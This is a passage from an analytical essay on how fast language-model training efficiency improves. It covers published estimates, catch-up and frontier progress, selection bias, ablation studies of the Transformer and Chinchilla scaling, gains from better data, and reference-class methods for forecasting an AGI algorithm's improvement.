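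*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is the regression on text prediction. The second is a guess of about a fourfold improvement a year by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the third comes from the falling price of running models. Because these estimates may measure different things, their agreement is weak support for any one rate of improvement in training efficiency.

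Some forecasters choose a cautious figure. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites the factor of 6 but assumes that better chips, higher spending and better methods together raise effective compute only tenfold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, so better methods would account for only a factor of 2 of the tenfold increase. In October 2026, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) found that published rates still differed by an order of magnitude.

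### Catching up and pushing the frontier

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the highest recent estimate. It covers only catch-up progress, which is how fast the compute needed to reach a level of capability falls once somebody has reached it. It does not cover progress at the frontier, which is how much the most capable systems improve because of better methods.

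Catch-up is easy to observe, because people do use less compute to train models that match older ones. Measuring frontier progress would require knowing how much compute the old methods would have needed to match the newest systems, and nobody runs that experiment. Hernandez and Brown estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million times from 2012 to 2018 by multiplying the 300,000-fold growth of the largest training runs by a 25-fold efficiency gain. They called this estimate speculative. The 25-fold gain came from matching AlexNet, and they had to assume that it also applied to far larger systems.

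The simple regressions assume that a better method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, which would make catch-up and frontier progress equally fast. In practice, there are several reasons to expect catch-up to be faster. The first success proves that a level of performance is possible, and its methods may leak. Once a large model exists, developers can also train a small one on its answers. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which learned from an existing language model and kept 97% of its abilities for about 3% of the compute used to train the original.

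To measure catch-up, the researcher used an index that averages ten tests. For each level of the index, the researcher listed the models that set a new record for the least training compute, then fitted a line to their compute over time. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted toward the better-supported levels was 57-fold a year.

The slopes of the separate lines range from a factor of 2 a year at one level to 30,000 at another. The steepest line begins with Grok 3, which was trained with an enormous amount of compute. About a week later, Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less, by the available estimates. The gap arose because Grok 3 used far more compute than that level required, not because training methods improved tenfold in a week. Without Grok 3 and another very large model, the weighted average falls to 44, while the median stays at 16.

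The researcher settled on a factor of 20 for catch-up, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. One critic in the comments called the method unreliable but still expected the compute needed for a high score to fall about 13-fold over the following year. The critic thought such figures overstate true catch-up, because developers increasingly train for the tests and reasoning models use more compute when they run, but also considered a factor of 3 too low.

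Mertens and colleagues found that the least compute any major developer needed for a modest score on a general-knowledge test fell 50-fold between January 2023 and the end of their sample. In the same data, the training compute of the best model rose nearly 5,000-fold, and compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models. Their figures for the largest company models rely on outside estimates, but the pattern remained when they excluded those models.

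A range that combines the two kinds of progress can therefore mislead. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on whether governments could restrain advanced AI, puts past progress at 3 to 60 times a year. The lower figure is roughly that of the early regressions, and the upper figure is for catch-up. Catch-up is the right measure for the paper's subject because it determines how soon someone could train a dangerous model on a small cluster that no government monitors.

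For the first AGI algorithm, the catch-up rate would indicate how quickly the compute needed to reproduce its abilities falls, and the frontier rate how quickly better methods make the best systems more capable. Neither rate includes the gains that first made those abilities possible. Hernandez and Brown think these earlier gains are often larger. They guess that an older game-playing program might have needed a thousand times as much compute as AlphaGo to play Go equally well. Like the largest gains in the census, such gains would come before the first AGI algorithm exists.

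### Selection bias in the regressions

The early regressions wrongly treat all models from the same year as if their makers had equally good methods. Mertens and colleagues compared models from the same developer and period, and found that those at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times more efficiently than those at the 10th. Whitfill (2025) showed in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that such differences in efficiency bias the estimated rate of progress if they are related to how much compute developers use.

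If the laboratories with the best methods also do the largest training runs, their models will be better for both reasons. But the data include only compute, so compute will look more useful than it is. In the simplified formula, b will be too high and c/b too low, which will understate progress. If laboratories with better methods use less compute, b will be too low and the formula will overstate progress.

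Whitfill worked this out for the amount of training data, leaving out the size of the network. With q again as the yearly rate of progress, the model is

ln L = ln B − β ln D − βqt − βε

where ε is how much better a laboratory's methods are than the trend for that year. Nobody observes ε, so the regression leaves it out. Whitfill proved that if ε and ln D are positively correlated, the estimate of q is too low, and if they are negatively correlated, it is too high. The proof requires that datasets grew over time, that more data helps and that methods improved. It also requires that any negative correlation is not too strong.

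To see how large the error could be, Whitfill took the real dataset sizes and dates from *Algorithmic progress in language models* and generated artificial losses with a known rate of progress, 45% a year. He ran 1,000 simulations for each degree of correlation. With a correlation of 0.5, the regression gave a rate of 16.5% a year, and with a correlation of −0.5 it gave 93%. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumed laboratories differ.

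There are good arguments for either direction. A company with a large dataset probably has skilled engineers, who also develop better methods. But a company already ahead because of its methods may see no need to pay for a larger run.

The limited evidence weakly suggests that the regression overstates progress. In experiments that vary only the amount of data, β is about 0.37, but the regression on published models gave about 0.04. If selection explains the whole difference, the regression overstates the rate of progress about ninefold. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and training would become only 12% more efficient each year, which is close to the rate for the median algorithm family. Whitfill calls this a first-pass estimate because the two values could differ for many other reasons. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes the difference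 to the sizes of the models in its dataset. Still, the reviewer for Epoch AI, who had worked on that paper, conceded that the criticism was potentially devastating.

Mertens and colleagues also saw signs that developers of smaller models use compute more efficiently, which would again lead to overstatement, but the relationship was not statistically significant. They include a separate term for each developer, which controls for lasting differences between companies but not for differences between one company's models. Using the LLaMA families avoids the bias in estimating k, because the recipe is the same within each family, but it leaves only twelve models to estimate k from.

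Direct comparisons don't depend on such a regression. Hernandez and Brown trained the networks themselves and found that efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. Epoch AI compared GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with a much better recent model that used the same amount of training compute, and found a factor of 2 to 5 a year. A ninefold overstatement is hard to reconcile with these results, unless the cases compared are unusually favourable.

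### A class defined by success

Trends in the training efficiency of neural networks may well be favourable examples of algorithmic progress, because neural networks turned out to be the most successful branch of AI. Grace's 2013 report covered machine learning more broadly and found that gains in accuracy were shrinking in many areas. Someone who chose machine learning as a reference class then might have forecast slow improvement for the first AGI algorithm. The training-efficiency trends also start in 2012, when AlexNet's success drew in a great deal of money and talent, and leave out decades of earlier work on neural networks.

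In 2022, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used modern techniques to retrain a 1989 network that read handwritten digits. He cut its error rate by 60% without making the network larger. The improvement is clear but modest for 33 years, although a change in error can't be converted directly into a saving of compute.

Training efficiency can improve steadily even as gains in accuracy shrink. A network that labels 98% of photographs correctly can gain at most two percentage points, but the compute needed to reach that accuracy could keep halving for years. Grace's finding is therefore more a reason for caution about the class than evidence that its efficiency was stagnating.

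Hernandez and Brown acknowledged that all their tasks had attracted large investments and seen obvious progress. They suspected that people invest most in problems where progress is already happening, and thought the gains might be small for some kinds of reasoning. The doubt about reasoning has weakened since 2020. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress contributed a factor of 11 on a set of difficult mathematics problems, compared with 7.5 on the general-knowledge test.

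Starting at a breakthrough helps because the record includes the early years that competitions tend to miss. But private investment in AI start-ups rose from $7 billion in 2012 to $40 billion in 2018, so this trend, like the one for computer chips, probably depended on growing effort.

### Speed and smoothness

The evidence for fast progress in this class is better than the evidence for smooth progress. The early central estimates range from 1.7 to 2.8 times a year and most later ones are higher, although the true rate could be much lower because of selection bias. Many of these estimates come from regressions that assume a constant rate and so can't test whether progress was smooth.

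The networks that set records for matching AlexNet show some unevenness.

| Network | Year | Total gain over AlexNet | Share of all doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times | 38% |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 11 times | 25% |
| ShuffleNet, version 1 | 2017 | 21 times | 17% |
| ShuffleNet, version 2 | 2018 | 25 times | 5% |
| EfficientNet | 2019 | 44 times | 15% |

The largest step accounted for 38% of the progress, a smaller share than in the matrix-multiplication video (58%) or the maximum subarray problem (50%). The trend looks regular over seven years, but no new record was set for about three years after GoogLeNet, so anyone extrapolating from 2014 to 2016 would have been too optimistic.

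Scores averaged over many tests look smoother. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best language models rose roughly in a straight line over time, though it may have started rising almost twice as fast in April 2024. This series combines better methods with growing compute, so a straight line would not prove that methods improved steadily. The acceleration is also uncertain, because their detection method reported an acceleration 38% of the time when tested on artificial data that had none.

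The regression by Mertens and colleagues estimates a separate level of efficiency for each of three periods, which allows the rate of progress to vary. Shared progress was worth a factor of about 7.8 by the middle period, from October 2023 to June 2024, and 7.5 by the last. All of the measured gain therefore came in the first half, but the margins of error are just wide enough that progress could have been steady throughout.

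## Experiments on where the training gains came from

Regressions on published models estimate how fast training became more efficient, but they don't identify which changes were responsible. Ablations test individual changes more directly. Researchers train one model with an improvement and another without it, then compare how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If the model without the improvement needs twice as much compute, the improvement is worth a factor of 2. A few large factors would suggest that progress came mainly from insights, and many small ones that it came from tinkering.

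### Removing improvements one at a time

*Algorithmic progress in language models* gives an estimate that amounts to a 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to explain this estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They ran their ablations on a small Transformer with 3.6 million adjustable values. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design behind most current language models. It processes all the earlier words in a passage together and learns which matter for predicting the next one.

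| Change | What it affects | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing before each layer instead of after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 times |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | The rule for adjusting the network's values | 1.67 times |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | How the network represents word order | 1.44 times |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | The function that units apply to their inputs | 1.17 times |
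| A simpler kind of normalization | As in the first row | 1.09 times |
| A different learning-rate schedule | How the size of the adjustments changes during training | Under 1.05 times |

None of these changes doubled efficiency on its own, and their combined gain was smaller than the separate gains would predict. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" Transformer with the older activation function, normalization, word-order encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate factors predicts that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run worse than a Model T because the other parts don't suit the engine. Multiplying published gains together therefore tends to overstate the total.

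Counting operations also understates the value of such refinements. Several barely reduced the compute needed but made training more stable, and other popular techniques save time or energy without changing the number of operations. Still, these refinements account for almost none of the 22,000-fold gain in a model this small.

### Two curves with different slopes

Small models may be the wrong place to look for the source of training gains, because tests on them can miss most of the benefit of scale-dependent improvements. These are changes of method whose benefit grows with the compute used, much as merge sort's advantage over insertion sort grows with the length of the list.

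Before the Transformer, the leading language models used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read one word at a time and carry a running memory forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes, up to about 20 and 29 million adjustable values, and fitted a curve to the best results of each design:

L = 1.9 + A·C^(−α)

As before, L is the loss and C is the training compute. They estimate that a perfect model would have a loss of 1.9. Any loss above that is avoidable, and α determines how quickly more compute removes it.

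| Design | A | α | Extra compute needed to halve the avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 39.7 | 0.067 | 31,000 times |
| Retro Transformer | 74.9 | 0.089 | 2,400 times |
| Modern Transformer | 86.2 | 0.093 | 1,700 times |

The LSTM has a lower α than the Retro Transformer, so the multiple of the Retro Transformer's compute that it needs to reach the same loss grows by a factor of about 13 each time the avoidable loss halves. If the two designs had the same α, this multiple would be constant. Setting the two losses equal shows that an LSTM needs about 0.000077 × C^0.33 times as much compute to match a Retro Transformer trained with compute C.

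| Compute used by the Transformer | Compute an LSTM needs to match it |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ operations | 14 times as much |
| 10¹⁸ | 62 times |
| 10²⁰ | 280 times |
| 10²² | 1,300 times |

Every tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles the Transformer's advantage. The two kinds of Transformer have nearly the same slope, so the later refinements seem to give about the same gain at every scale.

The other scale-dependent change is in how developers divide a compute budget, which can train a large network on little text or a smaller one on more. Kaplan and colleagues published a rule in 2020 that favoured large networks. Under that rule, developers with a hundred times as much compute should make the network about 29 times larger and use 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that both should grow about equally, so the same increase in compute would make each about ten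 times larger. This corrected balance is known as Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it.

The old rule went wrong partly because Kaplan's team had tested only small models, where the mistake wastes little compute. According to the formula in *On the Origin*, following the rule wastes a little under 20% of the compute at 10²⁰ operations and about 70% at 10²². These figures are calculated rather than measured, and they assume that developers followed the old rule, which is unclear for many models.

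### The share of two changes

For the compute budgets of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate a total gain of 3,360 times over the LSTM.

| Source of the gain | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, under the old rule | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Chinchilla scaling | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |

The last row includes a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, in which only part of the network processes each word. The team took that factor from other studies. The total leaves out gains from better data and better ways of splitting text into units, because the published estimates were too uncertain. The changes in the table leave a factor of about 6.5 of the original 22,000 unexplained.

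The two scale-dependent changes together account for 88% of the doublings. An earlier version of the paper reported 91%, but for 2017 to 2025. That figure is also a share of doublings, since the two changes multiplied efficiency by about 8,460, and all the changes together multiplied it by 21,400. Between the two versions, the total for 2023 fell from 6,930 to 3,360 while the share fell only from 89% to 88%, so the share is better established than the total.

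On these figures, progress in language-model training was even lumpier than in the matrix-multiplication video, with 72% of it coming from the largest step. However, the experiments don't break the Transformer into parts. It combined several ideas, some already used in other networks, so a finer division would make the record look less lumpy.

The extrapolation is a bigger problem. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the earlier version inferred gains at 10²³ operations from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and less than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. The slopes could change between those scales. Gundlach and colleagues tested what happens if the difference between the slopes is 25% smaller or larger than they measured, holding the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed. The total then ranges from 485 to 35,860, although the two changes still account for most of it.

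The team acknowledges that the LSTM might also have done better with more careful tuning. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and far less time on scaling LSTMs. Plain gradient descent looked much worse than newer optimizers for training Transformers until someone found settings that nearly closed the gap.

### A second experiment on compute dependence

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes another test, in which a team at the University of Chicago sorted improvements into compute-independent ones, which already help small models, and compute-dependent ones, which help only large models. One compute-dependent improvement, multi-query attention, saves memory when a model reads text. When it appeared in 2019, people tested it mostly on small models, where memory was not a problem, so its value became clear only later.

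*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), the paper behind Josephson's article, reports experiments that added improvements to a reduced version of GPT-2, with 165 million parameters instead of 1.5 billion. Three compute-independent changes together produced a gain of about 3.5 times, while the compute-dependent ones did nothing or made the small model slightly worse. Published estimates of the Transformer's gain at large scale range from 10 to 50 times, and Josephson guesses that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99% of the total gain.

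This guess agrees with Gundlach and colleagues' result but adds little independent support. The Chicago team trained at only one scale, so they could show that some changes don't help a small model but not that they help a large one. For evidence about large models, they relied on the literature and on which techniques the largest models used. One of the three compute-independent changes, FlashAttention, saves time without reducing the number of operations, so their factor of 3.5 may not be comparable with the ablation results.

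The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows that a compute-dependent idea can help a developer who is short of chips. Its final training run took 2.8 million processor-hours, compared with about 31 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. Josephson attributes the difference mostly to compute-dependent techniques. DeepSeek was short of chips only compared with its largest competitors, and its training run was still much larger than any of these experiments.

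### Gains from better data

Gundlach and colleagues measured how well models predict a fixed collection of text, so their tests could not detect gains from better training data. Beren argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data matters more than the learning method, though he sees signs that methods have recently begun to contribute more. Steven Byrnes's 2026 essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* divides the whole record of LLM algorithmic progress into five categories.

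| Category | Examples | Byrnes's rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning method | Mixture-of-experts, better optimizers | Probably under 10 times since 2018, not counting the Transformer |
| Longer passages | Ways to save memory when reading long texts | Very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, less precise arithmetic | Perhaps 20 times over a careless first version, with a ceiling |
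| Data | Experts' writing, filtering, distillation | Important, but he has no general figure |
| New abilities | Training on human feedback, reasoning, handling images | Not measurable as efficiency |

Byrnes describes himself as far from an expert and wrote the essay quickly. He checked his account against nanochat, a recent program by Andrej Karpathy that matches the 2019 model GPT-2 on tests of reasoning and knowledge. Nanochat costs $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2, a roughly 600-fold drop in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware cut the cost by a factor of 6, a better learning method by 5, tuning by 2.5 and better data by 8. He chose these factors, which multiply to 600, to show that his account could fit, and did not measure them.

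He also thinks that companies count some gains twice. Suppose a laboratory uses 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips, and communication between them lowers the figure to 40%. If its engineers then raise it back to 60%, they may report a 1.5-fold improvement in software. An outsider would see only that the laboratory has more chips and uses them as efficiently as before. One of Byrnes's commenters listed large training runs from 2019 to 2025 that used between 30% and 55% of peak speed. The figure did not rise steadily over that period, which fits this account.

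Other readers challenged the categories. One argued that training a model to reason should count as a gain in efficiency, because a small model trained this way can match a larger one that wasn't. This reader also pointed out that better methods often create the better data. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned Go from data its own algorithm generated by playing against itself. Another commenter listed more than a dozen newer techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested. Someone replying for the paper said the team knew about these but had set out to explain only the period from 2012 to 2023.

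The effects of data and methods are hard to separate after the fact, as one exchange shows. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher matched the score of two 2023 model families on a common test with about a tenth of their compute. A commenter took this as evidence of large gains from methods. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about twenty times as much text from books, which could explain the difference equally well.

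*Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes a cleaner experiment. Models were trained on different combinations of public model recipes and public text collections, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025, and scored on ten fairly easy tests. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text gave a gain of 12 times, and switching recipes between the same years gave 3.7 times. The data therefore supplied about two thirds of the doublings.

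As with the Transformer refinements, these gains don't multiply. The product of the two factors is 44, but replacing both the recipe and the text gave a gain of only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57 times a year. According to the paper, careful filtering may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from text of mixed quality.

This result is compatible with the Transformer being important, since even the 2019 recipe used one. But it suggests that the gains since then have come from a different kind of work. Building a good text collection means trying many filters and seeing which produce better models, so it depends more on experience than on insight. Gundlach's follow-up to the ablation study, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates that progress with data and model size held fixed is around 1.6× a year.

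### A few ideas or growing hardware

In the ablation results, the Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the efficiency gains, so progress was lumpy if measured idea by idea. But efficiency could still have risen smoothly from year to year, because each idea became more valuable as training runs grew.

The fitted curves show how large this second effect could be. The compute used for notable models grew about 4.1-fold a year. At that pace, the Retro Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows by 59% a year, or 16-fold in six years, even if nobody changes either design. Progress over those six years would be zero if the baseline were an earlier Transformer of the same design. A steady trend in efficiency therefore doesn't prove that researchers kept finding new ideas.

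One of Byrnes's commenters doubted that this effect explains the fast rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, because the paper's regression should show no progress if later models were no better for the same compute. The objection is right in principle, but the effects of compute and time are hard to separate in that regression.

The economist Robin Hanson had suggested a link between hardware and algorithms in 2013, after seeing figures from Grace's report on six domains. He was puzzled that the two improved at similar rates, since huge companies make hardware while many small groups, working much like artisans, make algorithms. Of the several common causes he considered, he thought the best fit was that faster computers let people explore more ideas. He later added that people may already know better algorithms whose high fixed overhead makes them worthwhile only on larger machines.

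Hanson's explanation predicts that algorithms will improve more slowly if hardware does. He also expected parallel algorithms, which do many steps at once, to keep improving while progress on serial ones slowed, because parallel hardware was still getting faster. The Transformer fits this prediction, since it can process the words of a training text in parallel, while an LSTM has to process them in order. But parallel processing saves time without reducing the number of operations, so it can't explain the gains that Gundlach and colleagues measured.

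Growth in hardware doesn't explain all the gains either. Epoch AI notes that language models improved over the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute, and considers better data a more likely reason.

### Improvement on fixed hardware

Suppose a team has the first AGI algorithm and a fixed number of computers. If most of the gains come from a few ideas, the algorithm might improve slowly for years and then become many times more efficient at once. The switch to the Transformer raised efficiency by a factor of 62 at a constant 10¹⁸ operations, so a large jump doesn't require growing hardware. But two major ideas in eleven years are too few to estimate how often such ideas appear.

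If growing hardware set the pace instead, progress would slow once hardware stopped growing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses the earlier version of the ablation paper to compare the two cases. From 2017 to 2025, efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the actual path of compute but would have risen only 155-fold at a constant 10¹⁸ operations. The doubling time is about 7 months in the first case and about 13 in the second. Nearly all of the 155-fold gain comes from the switch to the Transformer. After that switch, the figures in the paper's current version imply only about a 3-fold gain at this scale between 2017 and 2023, or roughly 20% a year. The median algorithm family improved by 15% a year at an input size of one million.

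The result depends heavily on the level at which hardware is fixed. For someone who had 10²² operations throughout, the same changes after 2017 would have been worth a factor of 9.6, or 46% a year. Even this may be too low, because it assumes that mixture-of-experts designs give a factor of 2 at every scale. Forethought cites two studies in which their benefit grows with scale, and in one of them it reaches a factor of 7 at 10²² operations. With that factor, the rate would be about 80% a year.

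Forethought concludes that scale dependence could raise or lower a forecast for fixed hardware. It lowers the forecast if the future resembles the past, because less of the past progress would have happened without more compute. But each new level of compute may make different ideas worthwhile, and ideas that work much better at that level are easier to notice. If AGI arrived soon after a large increase in compute, many such ideas might still be undiscovered, which would raise the forecast. Nobody can estimate their number from experiments on small models.

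Gains from data don't depend on growing hardware in the same way, since the 12-fold improvement appeared at a constant 10¹⁹ operations. They would help an AGI algorithm that learns from collected text, but would do little for the kind Byrnes expects, which would not get its abilities from training data.

Byrnes thinks people quickly come close to the best efficiency a given approach allows with the available data and hardware. He cites Christiano's 2018 guess that twenty good graduate students from 1990, given the hardware, data and ordinary software of 2017, might nearly have matched that year's best machine learning within three years. If Byrnes is right, a careless first version of AGI would improve quickly through engineering and then slow down until somebody found a better approach. The takeoff could still be sudden, because the early improvement might make a nearly useless program very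 capable. Byrnes considers the history of language models only weak evidence for this. He also expects the kind of AGI he has in mind to need very little compute to train, so its developers could test changes much faster than language-model developers can.

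## Choosing a class or combining them

The three classes typically improve at very different rates. Over five years, the price of an ordinary product falls by a little under a third, and the median algorithm family becomes about twice as fast at an input size of one million. The compute needed to train a neural network to a fixed level of performance falls more than 200-fold over the same period, if it falls threefold a year. The first AGI algorithm would belong to the two wider classes and perhaps to the narrowest, so a forecaster has to decide how much weight to give each one.

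### One case in many classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The English logician John Venn explained it in the nineteenth century with the case of John Smith, a man of 30 who lives in India and has cancer. In Venn's made-up figures, 98 in 100 men aged 30 live another year, compared with 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three figures can be correct, and Smith belongs to all three classes, so an insurer's estimate of his chance of surviving the year depends on which class the insurer uses.

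Venn thought the problem mild when one class lies inside another. He advised narrowing the class as long as the closer resemblance to the case at hand is worth more than the examples lost. He found the problem much harder when classes only partly overlap. Suppose nine in ten English people become ill in Madeira, while nine in ten people with tuberculosis get better there. An English patient with tuberculosis can't tell from these figures whether to go, because such patients might nearly all be exceptions to one rule or the other. Somebody would have to count English patients with tuberculosis separately.

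The three classes for AGI are nested, so they present the mild form of the problem. But AGI also belongs to classes that cut across these three. It would be extremely valuable software, and it might take weeks to test. If valuable programs tend to improve quickly and programs that are hard to test tend to improve slowly, neither tendency is enough to predict how quickly a program that is both will improve.

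Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem arises in some form under every major account of probability. That includes treating probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency, which some people hope will avoid the problem. In his view, the basic notion is conditional probability, such as the chance of survival given that someone is a man of 30. Venn's three figures then don't contradict each other, since each has its own condition, but an insurer still has to choose which one to act on.

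### The narrowest class with reliable statistics

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach's classic rule is to use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For AGI, a forecaster would narrow from all technologies to algorithms, then to AI algorithms, then to AGI algorithms. That last class has no members, so the forecaster has to use AI algorithms or a broader class.

The next broader class is the training of neural networks, which has hundreds of models to study. The reliability of its statistics is doubtful, because the published estimates differ widely and selection bias may have inflated them. A stricter forecaster would move to the still broader class of algorithm families, where the median improvement is 15% a year for one choice of input size. The rule therefore gives either a threefold improvement each year or a 15% one, and a slightly stricter standard of reliability is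 enough to change the answer. The rule also doesn't specify how to narrow a class. "Algorithms" could be narrowed to "methods for training neural networks", or just as well to "algorithms less than five years old", for which nobody has published a rate.

*A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, an essay on legal evidence, proposes making the choice less arbitrary by borrowing methods that statisticians use to choose between models. Dividing past cases into finer classes always fits them better, but each class average then comes from fewer cases, so these methods penalize extra classes. They could show whether separating neural networks from other algorithms improves predictions of past rates of improvement, but not whether the first AGI algorithm will be a neural network.

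According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can reduce the problem for someone who makes many predictions at once but can't solve it for an individual case. A bank that forecasts the outcomes of thousands of loans can check its errors in every group of borrowers it cares about, but a forecast about the first AGI algorithm is an individual case because there will be only one.

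### Combining two classes

Insurers often avoid the choice. A driver with three years of claims has a record that is relevant but short, while the average for similar drivers is stable but less personal, so the insurer mixes the two. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, a chapter of an open textbook for actuaries, derives the best mixture. Statisticians call the method partial pooling, and for reference classes it becomes

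forecast = w × (narrow mean) + (1 − w) × (broad mean)

w = n/(n + σ²/τ²)

The narrow mean is the average rate of the n independent cases in the narrow class. The variance σ² measures how much cases in that class differ from each other, and the variance τ² measures how much the true averages of different narrow classes differ from the broad mean.

The formula for w comes from minimizing the expected error. An average of n cases misses the narrow class's true average by σ²/n, in expected squared error, while the broad mean misses it by τ². If the errors are unrelated, the mixture has an expected squared error of

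w²σ²/n + (1 − w)²τ²

and the formula gives the w that makes this as small as possible. With no cases at all, w is zero and the forecast is the broad mean. As cases accumulate, w approaches one. It does so quickly if narrow classes differ greatly from each other, because the broad mean is then a poor guide to any of them.

For example, the two classes could be the training of neural networks, which improves about 3 times a year (a round figure close to the early regressions), and the median algorithm family, which improves 1.15 times a year. Because rates of improvement compound, it makes sense to average their logarithms, which are 1.099 and 0.140. With equal weights (w = 0.5), the average is 0.619, or a factor of about 1.9 a year.

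| Weight on neural-network training (w) | Yearly factor | Time to double | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.15 | 5 years | 2 times |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 25 months | 5 times |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 13 months | 22 times |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 9 months | 93 times |
| 1 | 3 | 8 months | 243 times |

The weight strongly affects the forecast, and it depends partly on how many independent cases the narrow class holds. *Algorithmic progress in language models* used 231 models. If each counted as a case, then even with σ² eight times as large as τ², w would be 0.97 and the forecast would be 2.9 times a year. But these models share designs, training text and often developers, so they are mostly evidence about a single trend. It is better to count each task on which somebody has measured training efficiency as one case, which gives five: image labelling, text prediction, translation, Go and the video game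 Dota.

Even those five aren't independent, since they relied on the same chips and the same surge of investment, and ideas spread from one to another. If the correlation between any two of n cases is ρ, the n cases count as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the five tasks count as 1.7. If we round that to two, w is 0.2 when σ² is eight times τ², 0.5 when it is twice τ², and 0.8 when it is half τ². Nobody knows which ratio is closest to the truth, because estimating τ² would require average rates for many classes of algorithm, all measured in the same way. Actuaries face a milder version of this difficulty, and according to the textbook, they sometimes set the ratio by judgment.

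The two rates in the example aren't strictly comparable either. The threefold figure is a fall in the compute needed for training, estimated from real models since 2012, and it includes some gains from better data. The 15% is a fall in the number of steps an algorithm needs in the worst case, averaged over decades, and it depends on input size. It is also a median, whereas the formula requires a mean. In the census, 14% of families improved by more than 1,000% a year, or at least 11-fold. They would raise the mean, calculated on logarithms, to at least 1.4 times a year even if no other family had improved. Using the median keeps these families, whose yearly rates have little meaning, from dominating the result, but it also leaves out the possibility that AGI would be one of them.

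A single blended rate can hide what the forecaster believes. Someone who thinks AGI is equally likely to improve like neural networks or like the median algorithm expects a five-year gain of either 243 times or 2 times. The blended rate gives 22 times, which this person considers unlikely. The formula also assumes that AGI belongs to the narrow class. If there is only an even chance that it does, a weight of 0.8 on that class should fall to 0.4, which lowers the blended rate from 2.5 to 1.7 times a year.

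Another way of combining classes is to keep several forecasts and shift weight between them as evidence arrives. A report for Open Philanthropy used this method around 2021 to estimate when AGI would arrive. It took its starting assumptions partly from classes such as ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build. Its central version began with weights that the report acknowledges were based on intuition: 30% each for models based on calendar time, research effort and compute, and 10% for AGI being impossible. It then shifted weight towards those under which AGI was less likely to have arrived by 2020. The central estimate was an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, and plausible inputs gave a range of 1% to 18%.

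The same procedure would work for an AGI algorithm once one existed. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to efficiency growing by a factor of 3 a year and by a factor of 1.15 a year, and the algorithm becomes 1.6 times as efficient in its first six months. The two rates predict six-month factors of 1.73 and 1.07. If half-yearly results typically differ from the prediction by about 30%, the weight on the faster rate rises from 50% to about 70%. A few months of direct evidence could therefore matter as much as a long argument about classes, though the forecast would be less useful by then.

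### Hanson and Yudkowsky on broken trends

Forecasting from reference classes, often called the outside view, has good experimental support. People predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping more accurately if they recall when they finished last year, and imagining the details makes them more optimistic and less accurate. According to *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), Robin Hanson applied this lesson to AI in 2008. His reference class was the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which started a period of faster growth. From this pattern he predicted that after the next such change the economy's doubling time would fall to between a week and a month. He warned that people would again find excuses for treating the new case as an exception, as they had with internet companies.

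Yudkowsky replied with the Lucas critique, an argument from economics. Economists had observed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, a relation called the Phillips curve. It held while the American central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank accepted more inflation to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect rising prices, and the relation shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that people can rely on a trend under a new policy only if its causes stay the same.

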